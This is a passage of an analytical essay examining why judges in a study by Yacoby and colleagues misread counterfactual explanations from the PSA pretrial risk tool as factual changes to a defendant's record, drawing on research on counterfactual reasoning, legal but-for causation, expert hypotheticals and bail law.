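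The study also tested only one way of presenting the explanation. Straight after a decision, the judges saw short lists of changes in boxes and were then asked about revising the decision. That order could itself suggest that something about the case had changed. The results do not show whether judges would make the same mistake with a sentence, a chart, or an explanation shown together with the original recommendation. Yacoby and colleagues suggest legal training as one reason for the misreading, but they did not test the same screens on people from other professions.

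The invented cases are another limitation. A real defendant has a fixed record that the lawyers in the room can confirm. The researchers had made up some of these defendants' details, so a judge could reasonably suppose that they had changed more of them. The factual reading might therefore be less common in court, or someone might correct it sooner. But hearings are short and no researcher is listening for the factual reading, so it could also go unnoticed.

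The judges also had less information than usual. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that judges in a Wisconsin trial of the PSA always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident as well. P7 told Yacoby and colleagues that much of the decision depends on the alleged facts. The study also used only cases of men charged with non-violent crimes, which left out the charges for which release decisions are most contentious.

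Finally, the judges already had habits in using the PSA. P7 admitted never looking at its recommendations when making decisions in court. P3 had been asked to follow them in what P3 understood to be a pilot program. With either habit, an explanation can do little to change the outcome. Judges who are new to the tool and still deciding how much to trust it might pay more attention to what would change its recommendation.

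### The search for a replication

No replication or larger trial with judges appears to have been published by December 2026. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covers how algorithmic advice affects judicial decisions, but it cites no trial of explanations with judges. This is only weak evidence that none has been published, because they did not search exhaustively and do not cite Yacoby and colleagues' study either.

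The closest related work is an Italian project on reducing commercial rents after the Covid lockdowns. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts*, asked 30 judges to set rent reductions in invented cases, and used their 557 answers to train a model. They also asked judges, lawyers, scholars and law students to rate counterfactual examples in a survey. Such ratings show whether people like an explanation, but not what a judge would do with one while deciding a case.

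Other recent experiments have included either explanations or legal professionals, but not both. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts made parole decisions with and without AI advice, some of which came with explanations about fairness. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* surveyed 146 people who work in American criminal courts, using three invented cases. It examined the effects of defense lawyers, bail practices and guidelines, and only about a dozen of the participants (8.3%) were judges.

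The Wisconsin trial is much larger, but it tested the PSA without counterfactual explanations. Court staff in Dane County gave the judge the PSA report when a case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the first randomized field trial of such a tool with judges. The trial covered 1,891 cases and found no significant difference in how often decisions were wrong about reoffending. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases.

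The same method could test explanations. Staff could give every judge the PSA report and use the case number to decide which reports include the counterfactuals. Researchers could then count revisions, which Yacoby and colleagues did not report. Without interviews, however, they could not tell whether a judge had learned something about the tool or thought the defendant's record had changed.

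## Reading a hypothetical change as a fact

One line on Jay McGrath's screen shows his recommendation changing from D to B if he has one recent failure to appear instead of two or more. A judge can read this line in three ways. In the factual reading, someone has revised McGrath's record, and he now has one recent failure to appear. In the hypothetical reading, the change is imaginary. In the tool-focused reading, the change is also imaginary, but the judge uses it to learn how the tool behaves. Yacoby and colleagues intended the tool-focused reading.

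### What each reading leads a judge to say

These invented remarks show how a judge might respond to McGrath's screen under each reading:

| On the screen | Factual reading | Hypothetical reading | Tool-focused reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent failure to appear: D to B | "He only missed one, so I'll ease the conditions." | "He missed at least two, so my decision stands." | "The D depends on those hearings. Why did he miss them?" |
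| A pending charge: D to F | "What is the other charge?" | "He has no other charge." | "Would a shoplifting case really take him to an F?" |
| Changes in both directions | "Which of these is he?" | "He is none of these." | "One fact either way moves the D, so I'll rely on it less." |

The judges' first remarks in the study fit the factual column, but their remarks after the researchers corrected them fit the hypothetical column. P7 reasoned that "if he's the same person he was to begin with", the decision should be the same. P8 said, "If the person's different, that's definitely relevant to me." Both no longer believed the change had happened, but they still took the explanation to be about the defendant.

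Reading the change as hypothetical is accurate about McGrath but leaves out how the tool behaves. P6 asked why a change that didn't happen should affect the decision. One answer is that the tool would in fact have recommended a B for the imagined record. Knowing this gives a judge a possible reason to reconsider how much weight to give the D, even though nothing about McGrath is different.

Some information about the tool would have helped P8. A defendant aged 20 or younger with no record had a new-arrest score of 2, and P8 objected that he had only the current charge. The score came from his age, for which the PSA adds two points. The study's explanations would not have shown this, because they listed only edits that changed the recommendation. A defendant with this profile already gets an A, the mildest recommendation, so making him older would lower his score without changing the recommendation.

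P4 came closest to the tool-focused reading. When the researchers asked whether a jump of several letters would change P4's decision, P4 said it would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and about why the tool was "this sensitive". But P4 also said that a jump from B to E would cause concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough", which is a reason to be stricter with the defendant rather than to trust the tool less. P4 was also talking about a possible future case. So a judge can reach the tool-focused reading in conversation, but the study has no clear example of a judge reaching it unprompted and using it to decide a case.

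### Why the comprehension questions missed the mistake

The judges answered three questions about McGrath's screen before they saw any cases. One asked whether the model would rate him as less risky in a "hypothetical situation" where he had missed only one hearing in the past two years. Another asked whether the recommendation would have been B if he had never been sentenced to incarceration. The correct answer was no, because it would have been C. Half the judges got this last question wrong on their first try, but only because they read the line above the right one.

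These questions tested only whether judges could match a change to a letter. All three readings require that, so the answers could not show whether a judge had read the hypothetical change as a fact.

The questions also described a "hypothetical situation", which was a cue to imagine something. When judges later read an explanation during a case, they were asked which release option to choose, and had to remember without that cue that the changes were imaginary.

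During the live training for the last four judges, the researchers asked a harder question, which was whether a judge would depart from the model's recommendation if they thought McGrath's missed hearings should carry little weight, perhaps because of extenuating circumstances. This comes close to testing the tool-focused reading. But the researchers asked it only during the training, when the explanation was the topic of conversation, and not when the judges were deciding cases.

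A better test would come straight after an explanation and ask about the defendant's actual record:

*How many pretrial hearings has Jay McGrath missed in the past two years: one, two or more, or is it impossible to tell?*

A judge with the factual reading would answer "one", or "impossible to tell" if the other changes on the screen made the judge unsure. A judge with either of the other readings would answer "two or more".

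Researchers could separate the hypothetical reading from the tool-focused one by asking judges which entries in McGrath's record most need checking before anyone relies on the D. His recent missed hearings and his sentence to incarceration are good answers, because changing either would lower the recommendation. Removing only his older missed hearing would leave him at D, so a judge who chose it would probably not be using the explanation.

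Asking about the actual record could also alert judges to their mistake and change how they read later screens. Researchers could avoid this by asking only half the judges, or by waiting until the last case.

### How people understand counterfactual sentences

The judges' mistake is surprising because people usually understand counterfactuals easily in conversation. Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016), in *Understanding Counterfactuality*, review experiments on sentences such as "If Tom had studied hard, he would have passed the test". This sentence describes an imagined case in which Tom studied hard and passed, and implies that he actually did neither.

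The verb forms in "If Tom had studied hard, he would have passed the test" are an important clue that Tom didn't study hard. They are in the subjunctive mood, which speakers often use for something they and their listeners know to be false. "If Tom studied hard, he passed the test" is in the indicative mood and leaves open whether he studied hard.

Byrne (2026) argues in *Imaginative Thought* that people who hear a counterfactual think about both the imagined case and the presumed facts from the start, and keep track of which is which. Some of the evidence comes from eye movements. In *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019) played short stories to Spanish students as they looked at four pictures. One picture showed oranges and pears, another showed the same fruit crossed out, and the other two showed different fruit. Some of the students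 who heard "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears" looked at both the plain picture and the crossed-out one, and they began looking at the crossed-out one within half a second. Others looked only at the plain picture, which matched the imagined case.

Questionnaires show similar differences between people. In one study that Kulakova and Nieuwland review, participants chose what a counterfactual sentence implied. About 50% chose the opposite of what the sentence described, rising to 67% for sentences about causes or definitions, such as one about butter that would have melted if someone had heated it. The judges' task should have been easier, because they had McGrath's record on the screen, while these participants had only the sentence.

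The judges' task was harder in another way, because after reading an explanation, a judge had to return to the actual defendant and decide about him. Kulakova and Nieuwland describe an experiment by Ferguson and Cane in which people read that David would have read a poster easily if he had been wearing his glasses. The next sentence said that he found the words either clear or blurry. "Clear" contradicts the implied fact that he had no glasses on. The researchers measured a brain response that is usually stronger for words that don't fit, but it did not differ between "clear" and "blurry", even in people with good working memory. When people had time to complete such sentences themselves, they got the facts right.

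Switching from an imagined case back to the real one may therefore take some effort. McGrath's screen had four imagined cases, some other defendants' screens had six, and the judges were talking aloud while they read. But they had far more time than the readers in Ferguson and Cane's experiment, so mental effort alone probably doesn't explain why they held on to the mistake until someone corrected it.

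Kulakova and Nieuwland found good evidence that people can report both meanings of a counterfactual when asked, but only indirect evidence that people hold both in mind while reading. They also criticize researchers for assuming that counterfactuals have two meanings and then treating any extra mental effort as proof.

### The wording on the screen

The study's explanations lacked the usual grammatical clue that a change is hypothetical. For McGrath, the first option stated that the severity of the recommendation "decreases from D → B if" his recent failures to appear "changes from" two or more to just one. This wording is in the indicative and describes a change in his record as if it were an event. An ordinary counterfactual would state that the recommendation would have been B if he had missed only one hearing in the past two years, which implies that he missed more than one.

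An experiment in Kulakova and Nieuwland's review suggests why this could matter. Participants read that Darren either was or was not athletic, and then read a sentence beginning "If Darren had been athletic". They read it more slowly when they knew he was athletic, because the grammar had led them to expect the opposite. The indicative "If Darren was athletic" did not slow them down when it conflicted with what they knew. A judge who had just read that McGrath missed at least two hearings would likewise get no sign from the grammar that "changes from" described something untrue.

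The indicative sentence "The recommendation decreases if this fact changes" is a natural way to state a rule about the tool, which is what the researchers wanted to convey. But judges can also read it as news of an update.

The text around the options was much clearer. In a paragraph above the boxes, the researchers explained that the boxes showed what would happen if "we were to hypothetically change the same defendant's profile", with "hypothetically" in bold, and asked the judge to answer about the "original defendant". The written instructions were less helpful. They described the counterfactuals as versions of the defendant that "aren't true but could be true", and "could be true" might suggest that the facts were still uncertain. In the live training, the researchers repeatedly called the changes hypothetical.

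The judges still misread the explanations, so the wording of the options cannot be the whole cause. It may have contributed if judges skipped the paragraph for the boxes, but the study did not track where they looked. Color did not distinguish the imagined recommendations from the actual one, because both were in red boxes. Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the screens might have caused the confusion. Nobody has yet shown judges the same explanations in both grammatical forms, which would be a simple way to measure how much the wording matters.

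### Being asked to decide again

The task itself may also have misled the judges, though this is an inference from the study's design that the researchers did not test. After each explanation, judges had to say again which release option they would "now choose" for the same defendant. In ordinary conversation, people who repeat a question after adding information usually think the information could change the answer. A new fact about the defendant is the most obvious thing that could change a release decision, so judges may have read the hypothetical change as a fact.

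The judges' comments give this some support. P4 recalled thinking "I was supposed to assume" that a risk factor had changed, which sounds like a guess about what the researchers wanted. P3 asked, "Am I supposed to take into account both options 1 and 2?" P1 and P8 were also trying to work out how to answer the question on the screen.

In experiments on moral judgment, people readily accepted an imagined circumstance when they answered a question a second time. Byrne describes asking participants to rate the acceptability of various immoral acts, such as an airline passenger demanding that a Muslim passenger be moved to another seat. The ratings were around 5 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then imagined circumstances that would make the act acceptable, for example that the other passenger had been threatening people. After twenty seconds of reading and imagining, they rated the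 act again at about 45 to 50, although they had learned nothing new.

Byrne concludes that imagination can change moral judgments. But the second question called for a rating "given the circumstances they had just considered", so participants may have been rating the situation they had imagined. The judges were in a similar position because the prompt on their screen was to decide "given this additional information", though they were also instructed to answer about the original defendant.

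Repeating the question probably wouldn't mislead judges by itself. Some of Byrne's participants only gave the act a label, such as racism, before rating it again, and they still rated it highly unacceptable. If the task misled the judges, it was probably because they saw what looked like new evidence before being asked again. Researchers could test this by showing judges the explanation before their first decision, or by asking what it shows about the recommendation instead of asking for a second decision.

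### When a PSA report really does change

The judges may also have thought they were seeing an updated report, because courts do update PSA reports. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) instructs staff to rescore part of the assessment if prosecutors change a nonviolent charge to a violent one, or the reverse. Staff also complete a new assessment when police arrest someone on a warrant for missing a pretrial hearing, even if there is no new charge. The missed hearing can then raise the scores.

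When a new warrant changes the scores, staff should tell the judge that the warrant is the only reason they changed. Some courts call the rescored assessment a "new PSA" and others an "updated PSA". A judge who has received such a message has learned that a score went up because one fact changed, which is very close to what the study's options appeared to mean.

All four of McGrath's imagined changes could also be real corrections. The examples in this table follow from the manual's scoring rules and its instruction to rescore entries that were wrong:

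| Imagined change | A real correction that would look the same |
|---|---|
| One recent failure to appear instead of two or more | Staff discover that he was in jail on the day of one missed hearing, so it doesn't count |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | Staff discover that they scored this entry incorrectly |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | His records contain two dates of birth, and the later one is correct |
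| A pending charge | Staff confirm that an unclear charge from another state is still open |

The idea that judges mistook the explanations for updates is also an inference. None of the judges Yacoby and colleagues quote mentions rescoring, but the idea fits how they spoke. P8 saw one failure to appear instead of two and asked, "Is that what I'm looking at now?" P3 asked whether two options "have changed now".

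The screens also differed from a real update, which gives the judge a single corrected report. In the study, the original record and recommendation stayed on the screen, and the boxes below them showed several incompatible changes. A judge who expected one update would have to work out which change was correct. This would explain why explanations in both directions caused so much trouble.

If experience with updates contributed to the mistake, judges in courts that don't use the PSA should make it less often. Yacoby and colleagues recruited only judges whose districts used the tool, and they acknowledge that this experience could have affected the results. But judges new to the tool might be confused because it is unfamiliar, so a fair comparison would need to give both groups the same training on it.

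### Mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

A judge who understands that the change is hypothetical can still mistake the explanation for a causal claim. For example, the judge might read that the tool would have recommended a C without McGrath's incarceration and conclude that incarceration made McGrath a greater risk.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested for this kind of mistake in two online experiments. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including the friend's education and whether he owned an office plant or rented a penthouse.

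The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second group learned that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

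For each factor, participants then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, they rated whether they would expect plant owners to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom buy a plant to increase his salary. Asking about both expectations and recommendations separates prediction from causation. For example, renting a penthouse may be a good sign that someone is rich, even though it is unlikely to make them rich.

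The group with explanations was more willing to recommend such actions than either of the other groups. But compared with the group that had seen only the AI's prediction, its members did not think the factors were significantly better predictors of salary. The explanations therefore seem to have affected beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was small overall and did not appear for education or for working in the public or private sector, two factors that participants already thought could raise Tom's salary if changed.

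The second experiment, with 271 participants, repeated the first and added a corrective note for half of each group. The note explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor's correlation with higher salaries does not mean it causes them. For people who saw counterfactuals, it added that the explanations also described these correlations. With the note, these people were about as willing to recommend the actions as those who had seen only the prediction. Both were still more willing than the control groups, so the note removed only the effect that the explanations had added to that of the prediction.

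These explanations used the subjunctive, "if Tom had owned an office plant", which implies that he did not own one. So wording that discourages the factual reading may do nothing to prevent the causal mistake. Correcting both mistakes also takes two separate explanations, one that McGrath's real record has not changed and another that the tool's points reflect correlations, not causes.

People do not always confuse counterfactuals with causes. In studies Byrne describes, people read about a drunk driver who hits a man taking an unusual route home. They tend to say that the crash would not have happened if the man had taken his usual route, but that the drunk driver caused it. People may find the distinction harder to make when they know little about how a system works, and Tešić and Hahn expect the causal mistake to be at least as common in unfamiliar subjects. Judges know pretrial cases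 well but may not know how the PSA assigns points.

### Predicting a system and deciding about a person

Other experiments show that people can learn about a system from counterfactual explanations when the task requires it. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four experiments with 731 participants. The AI system made decisions about a topic familiar to most people (alcohol and driving) or an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). Participants saw a series of cases, each with the system's decision and an explanation. In some experiments they then predicted the system's decisions in new cases, and in others they made the decisions themselves.

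Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". But counterfactuals did not help them predict the system any more accurately than causal explanations did, although they did make participants' own decisions more accurate. Byrne adds that both kinds of explanation help people predict a system better than no explanation does.

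Predicting what a system will do requires something like the tool-focused reading, because a participant has to apply what an explanation reveals about one case to another. The judges saw an explanation about one defendant and then decided about the same defendant, so they could finish the task without learning anything about the tool. This supports the idea that the task contributed to their difficulty, although Celar and Byrne's participants were not judges deciding whether to release someone.

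Participants made accurate judgments more often about driving, the more familiar subject, than about chemicals when the AI's decisions were correct, but less often when its decisions were wrong. They also found the explanations of wrong decisions less helpful for driving. Judges might similarly find it hard to learn a tool's rules when its recommendation conflicts with their experience and they think the tool is mistaken.

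Byrne's 2026 article describes newer experiments that tested whether counterfactuals could persuade people to change a decision. Participants chose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. An AI system then recommended the program they had not chosen. Among those who had made the usual choice, about a fifth to a quarter switched. About a third to nearly half switched when the system added that outcomes in previous cases would have been worse under their preferred program, but a causal explanation had no such effect.

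This shows that imagined alternatives can influence a decision about real events, but the explanation gave participants a reason to think that one program worked better. McGrath's explanation describes only how the tool would have scored a different record, which is not evidence about which release conditions would work better for him.

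## Legal training as an explanation of the misreading

Yacoby and colleagues propose a cause that lies in the judges themselves. They hypothesize that the judges struggled because of their legal training, and not because they lacked training in statistics or AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Judges learn counterfactual reasoning in law school and use it in their work.
2. This reasoning usually changes something that a party did in the events before the court.
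3. The explanations instead changed the defendant's past record, which was already fixed when police arrested him on the current charge.
4. Judges therefore took the changes for real ones.

Judges learn to reason counterfactually, but it is less clear that they imagine only changes to what a party did, or that they would mistake an unfamiliar kind of change for a real one.

### But-for causation

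American law students learn about but-for causation in their first year. An act is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who sues for negligence. The court imagines that the driver stopped and everything else stayed the same. The cyclist would have crossed safely, so running the light was a but-for cause of the injury. Suppose the driver's insurance had also expired. With valid insurance the driver would still have hit the cyclist, so the expired insurance was not a but-for cause, although driving without insurance was wrong.

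An injury can have several but-for causes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Under the opinion's but-for test, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The researchers made Jay McGrath's list the same way.

For Yacoby and colleagues, the important difference is that a judge might ask whether a victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had acted differently, but would not ask what would have happened if the defendant had been a different person, with a different history in the criminal justice system. They add that by the time of their arrest, defendants could no longer change their records.

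But the driver cannot go back and stop at the light either. All but-for questions are about a past that nobody can change, so being unable to change the past does not explain why judges would find the PSA's counterfactuals strange. A better distinction is between the events a court is judging and their background. The court is judging McGrath's alleged public intoxication, and his missed hearings are background.

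Some of the edits on his list are still quite close to an ordinary legal counterfactual. Imagining that McGrath attended a hearing he missed is much like imagining that the driver stopped, because both change something a person did. The age edit changes the fact that he is 23, which is not something he did, so if the hypothesis is right, judges should misread it more often than the edit to his missed hearings. The study does not count misreadings by type of edit. The judges it quotes mention changes to missed hearings and pending charges but never to age, though a handful of selected quotations is weak evidence.

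### Changing a person's race or sex

Discrimination law is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Yacoby and colleagues themselves note that many employment cases depend on whether a manager would have made the same decision if the plaintiff's race or gender had been different. The court in such a case imagines changing an attribute of the plaintiff, rather than the plaintiff's conduct, to find out how the manager makes decisions. The study's explanations likewise changed an attribute of the defendant to show how the tool makes recommendations.

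*Bostock* is a good example. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people because of their sex, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this protected him. The Court considered a male and a female employee who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. An employer who fires only the man for this attraction has fired him because of his sex.

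The opinion also imagines an employer who fires any employee known to be gay. At an office party, a model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Whether the employee is fired depends on the employee's sex. The example works only if readers can imagine the employee first as a man and then as a woman, and apply the employer's policy each time.

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an older case that the Supreme Court discusses, is even closer to the PSA because the employer applied a statistical rule. The department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The justices asked whether a woman would have been treated the same regardless of her sex. To answer, they only had to change one input to the rule, her sex, and see that the contribution changed. A judge could do the same with McGrath's age and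 see the D become an E.

Judges also use this reasoning outside employment law. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* describes the Supreme Court's unanimous March 2020 decision in a case against Comcast. The Court held that plaintiffs who sue under Section 1981, a civil rights law that covers contracts, must show that race was a but-for cause of their injury.

Yacoby and colleagues built a test of this kind into their study. They planned each set of cases to include two defendants who were identical except for name and race, and separated the two in the order of cases. If a judge treated them differently, race would be the obvious explanation.

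So legal counterfactuals are not always about what a party did. The researchers claim only that they usually are, and could reply that discrimination cases are a small part of a pretrial judge's work. Some of the eight participants may not have thought about an employment claim for years. That defense is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis, because the cause would then be the judges' daily work rather than their law school training.

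### Hypothetical questions to expert witnesses

Lawyers in criminal courts can test an expert witness's opinion by altering the facts. A lawyer may ask the expert a hypothetical question, which means asking for an opinion based on certain assumed facts. The opposing lawyer can then change the assumptions. According to *McElhaney on Litigation*, trial lawyers may alter the facts to see at what point the expert's opinion changes, depending on whether the other side originally put its question as a hypothetical. A course from the National Institute of Justice, a U.S. government research agency, describes adding facts that could lead the expert to the opposite conclusion.

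Suppose an engineer testifies that a truck's brakes must have failed because it took so long to stop on a dry road. A lawyer asks, "Would you still think so if the road had been wet?" If the engineer says no, the court learns that the opinion depends on the road having been dry. If a witness had described the road as wet, the lawyer could use that answer to attack the opinion. Even if everyone agrees that the road was dry, the answer shows how the engineer reasons. Similarly, a judge could learn from McGrath's list how the PSA's output depends on its inputs.

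Missouri's fairly permissive rules let a lawyer cross-examine an expert with facts that are not in evidence, as long as the question tests the witness's knowledge or the validity of the opinion, according to vLex's *Section 13.18 Hypothetical Questions* (2014). In *State v. Taylor*, the case behind this rule, a prosecutor asked a defense expert about the defendant's previous conviction for rape and murder. The conviction was real, and the expert had read the records before giving an opinion on the defendant's mental state, so the case only partly supports the comparison with the PSA's counterfactuals.

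In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth argues that courts need better ways to test evidence from machines, and proposes letting lawyers try different inputs before trial, "much like posing hypotheticals to human experts". One example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people, which defendants could use for a limited time without seeing its source code. A defense lawyer could enter assumptions that fit the defendant's account and see whether the result changed. Roth suggests that such testing could be as important as reading the code.

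Roth's article proposes a reform, so it does not show that judges are used to testing software in this way. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues that evidence law still gives people too few chances to challenge what machines report. Judges also differ in how many hypothetical questions they have heard, because lawyers can present an expert's opinion without asking any. Massachusetts's *Guide to Evidence* (2025) explains that its rule allows hypothetical questions but does not require them. The committee that drafted the equivalent federal rule, *Rule 705*, noted criticism that such questions were complex and encouraged partisan bias.

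All the same, the legal exercises have a lot in common with the explanations in the study:

| Exercise | Imagined change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence case | The driver stops at the red light | Would the cyclist still have been hurt? |
| Discrimination case | The employee is a woman instead of a man | Would the employer have made the same decision? |
| Cross-examination of an expert | The road was wet instead of dry | Would the engineer's opinion be the same? |
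| Counterfactual explanation | McGrath missed one recent hearing instead of two or more | Would the tool still recommend a D? |

The negligence case is the only one of the three legal exercises that fits the hypothesis's account of how judges reason.

### What judges have in court but lacked on the screen

The best reply in defense of the hypothesis is that judges have help following these exercises in court. When a lawyer asks an expert to assume different facts, the question is specific, an opponent is there to object, and everyone knows that the aim is to test the expert's opinion. A judge who can follow this in court might still not recognize the same exercise in a list of changes on a screen.

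Courts also explain hypothetical questions to jurors. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 332. Expert Witness Testimony* (2023) is a standard instruction for criminal juries in the state. If a lawyer has asked an expert a hypothetical question, the judge tells the jurors that the question asks the witness to assume certain facts, and that they must decide for themselves whether those facts have been proved. The instruction suggests that people without legal training can also confuse assumed facts with real ones, or at least that California's courts think this confusion is worth guarding against.

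This reply explains how judges could be good at legal counterfactuals and still misread the study's explanations, but it attributes the misreading mostly to the presentation. A nurse or an accountant looking at the same screen would also have no lawyer or opponent to rely on, so the lack of these cues is not specific to judges.

The judges had some cues, since the screen labeled the changes hypothetical and the live training explained their purpose. But they had no opponent to point out what a change was meant to test, and they had to answer a question about their own decision, not about the tool.

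That question may have prompted the wrong legal habit. When a lawyer changes the facts and asks an expert witness whether their opinion would change, the witness is supposed to accept the new facts for the moment and answer on that basis. Asking judges to decide again after showing them changed facts put them in the witness's position, but the designers wanted them to think like the cross-examiner. P4's belief that they were "supposed to assume" a change would be appropriate for a witness answering a hypothetical question.

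The word "hypothetical" may have misled judges too. In court, it often describes facts that one side hopes to prove. According to the Judicial Council's notes to its instruction for civil juries, *CACI No. 220. Experts*, a hypothetical question must rest on facts supported by the evidence. A judge with this in mind might take a "hypothetical" pending charge as an allegation that needed checking. P8 told Yacoby and colleagues that "if these things, hypothetically, if in fact these things are true", the recommendation might change. At that moment, P8 seems to have treated the hypothetical changes as possibly true.

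Both ideas are inferences from a few remarks, and most of the quoted judges spoke as if the change had already happened. But the ideas explain specifically how legal training could cause the factual reading, which the original hypothesis does not. A judge who meets an unfamiliar kind of counterfactual might ignore it or ask what it means, but it isn't obvious why the judge would believe it. If legal training did play a part, it may have done so because the exercise looked familiar to the judges, which is almost the reverse of what Yacoby and colleagues propose.

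### How to test the hypothesis

The study cannot show whether legal training mattered, because it had no comparison group without it. The judges also all had experience with the PSA, saw the same kind of screen and decided each case twice, and any of these could explain the misreading equally well. The experiments with lay people cannot serve as that comparison, because they used different explanations and tasks.

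The extra training in the second round made very little difference, and Yacoby and colleagues think this might point to a fundamental conflict between the explanations and judicial reasoning. But a short training session could also fail because the screen would confuse anyone. The researchers call for studies with a wider range of decision-makers to find out whether judges are unusual.

Pretrial officers who have never studied law would be the most useful group to compare with judges. They work with PSA reports, so unfamiliarity with the tool would not explain a difference between the groups, as it might if judges were compared with the public. Researchers could show both groups the same cases and ask how many hearings the defendant had actually missed. If officers made the mistake as often as judges, legal training would probably not be the cause.

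If officers misread the explanations much less often than judges did, the hypothesis would look stronger, but officers who calculate PSA scores may also understand the tool better than judges who only read the results. It would help to test a third group, prosecutors and defense lawyers from the same courts, who have legal training but do not make release decisions. If they misread the explanations as often as judges did, training would be the more likely cause. If they did as well as the officers, the cause would more likely be something about being a judge.

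Such a study would need many more participants than the original. If the researchers had added eight pretrial officers, at least five would have had to read the explanations correctly for the difference from the judges to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true rates of misreading were 90% for judges and 60% for officers, a study would need about 32 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90% and 75%, it would need about 100 in each.

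Researchers could also compare explanations that change the defendant's record with explanations that change the current charge, which some release matrices take into account. If Yacoby and colleagues' hypothesis is right, judges and lawyers should understand the second kind better, because the current charge is part of the case before the court. Pretrial officers should understand both kinds equally well.

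Varying the question would test whether judges were answering like expert witnesses. Half the participants would say which release option they would now choose, and the other half would say what the tool would recommend after the change. Everyone would then answer the same question about the defendant's actual record. If asking participants for their own choice caused many more mistakes among judges and lawyers, but not among officers, the habit of answering hypothetical questions would be a likely cause. If it caused more mistakes in all three groups, the cause would be the question itself, regardless of training.

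## Why judges set the explanations aside once they understood them

Correcting the judges' misreading did not lead them to use the explanations. P6 asked why a change that didn't happen should affect a decision, and that question is also a fairly good argument against using them. A release decision concerns the person before the court. Jay McGrath has missed at least two hearings in the past two years, so a statement about a man who missed only one is not about him. A judge who eased his conditions because of that statement would be crediting him with a record he doesn't have.

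McGrath's closeness to a boundary does not affect this argument, because any tool that sorts people into bands will put some of them near an edge. A lawyer who files a day late cannot ask the court to accept the filing on the grounds that it would have been on time a day earlier. The judge can also see the missed hearings in McGrath's record and decide how much they matter, so the list of imagined changes adds no new fact about him.

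### Individual assessment in bail law

Bail law supports the judges' starting point. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed bail of $50,000 that a federal court had set for each of twelve people charged with conspiracy under a law aimed at Communists. The government's evidence that they might flee was that four other people convicted under the same law had forfeited their bail. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough and that courts must set bail by standards relevant to ensuring that the particular defendant returns.

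In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets federal judges detain defendants they find dangerous. The Court relied partly on the Act's safeguards. At a hearing, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect other people from this defendant. The Act also lists what the judge must consider, including the charge, the strength of the evidence, and the person's family ties, employment, criminal history and record of appearing in court.

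State laws often contain similar lists. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* notes that Wisconsin judges must consider a defendant's ties to the community. Defense lawyers there sometimes tell the judge how long a defendant has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family nearby. The PSA's nine facts include none of this, so a judge who simply adopted the recommendation would not consider everything the law requires.

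*Stack* also raises a difficulty for the recommendation itself, because McGrath's D depends partly on how thousands of other people behaved. The PSA is easier to defend than the government's position in *Stack*, since it at least uses McGrath's own record. But a judge who wants an individual assessment has a reason to ask which facts about McGrath produced the D, and the explanation partly answers that.

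### An excused hearing and a doubtful record

The law requires judges to decide about McGrath, but it doesn't limit them to facts about him. If a witness claims to have seen him from across a dark street, for example, her eyesight affects how far a judge should believe her. Similarly, the explanation is evidence about the risk assessment that gave McGrath a D, so it matters to anyone who relies on that advice, as two versions of his case show.

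In the first version, McGrath missed exactly two hearings in the past two years, and a snowstorm had stopped the buses on one of those days. The court still issued a warrant, so the PSA counts that hearing. Judges do think about excuses like this. In an interview for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021), one judge pointed out that a missed hearing may reflect a lack of transportation rather than a risk to public safety.

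The judge accepts the excuse and wants to disregard that hearing, but the D still counts it in full. The list of changes lets the judge correct for this, because it shows that the recommendation would be B with only one recent missed hearing. A judge who kept the D as a starting point, or guessed that C was about right, would still be counting the hearing missed in the snowstorm against McGrath.

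The same excuse could also make no difference to the recommendation. The recommendation would still be D if the storm explained his older missed hearing instead, or if he had missed three recent hearings, because excusing one would leave two. A judge can't tell from the strength of an excuse how much it should change the recommendation.

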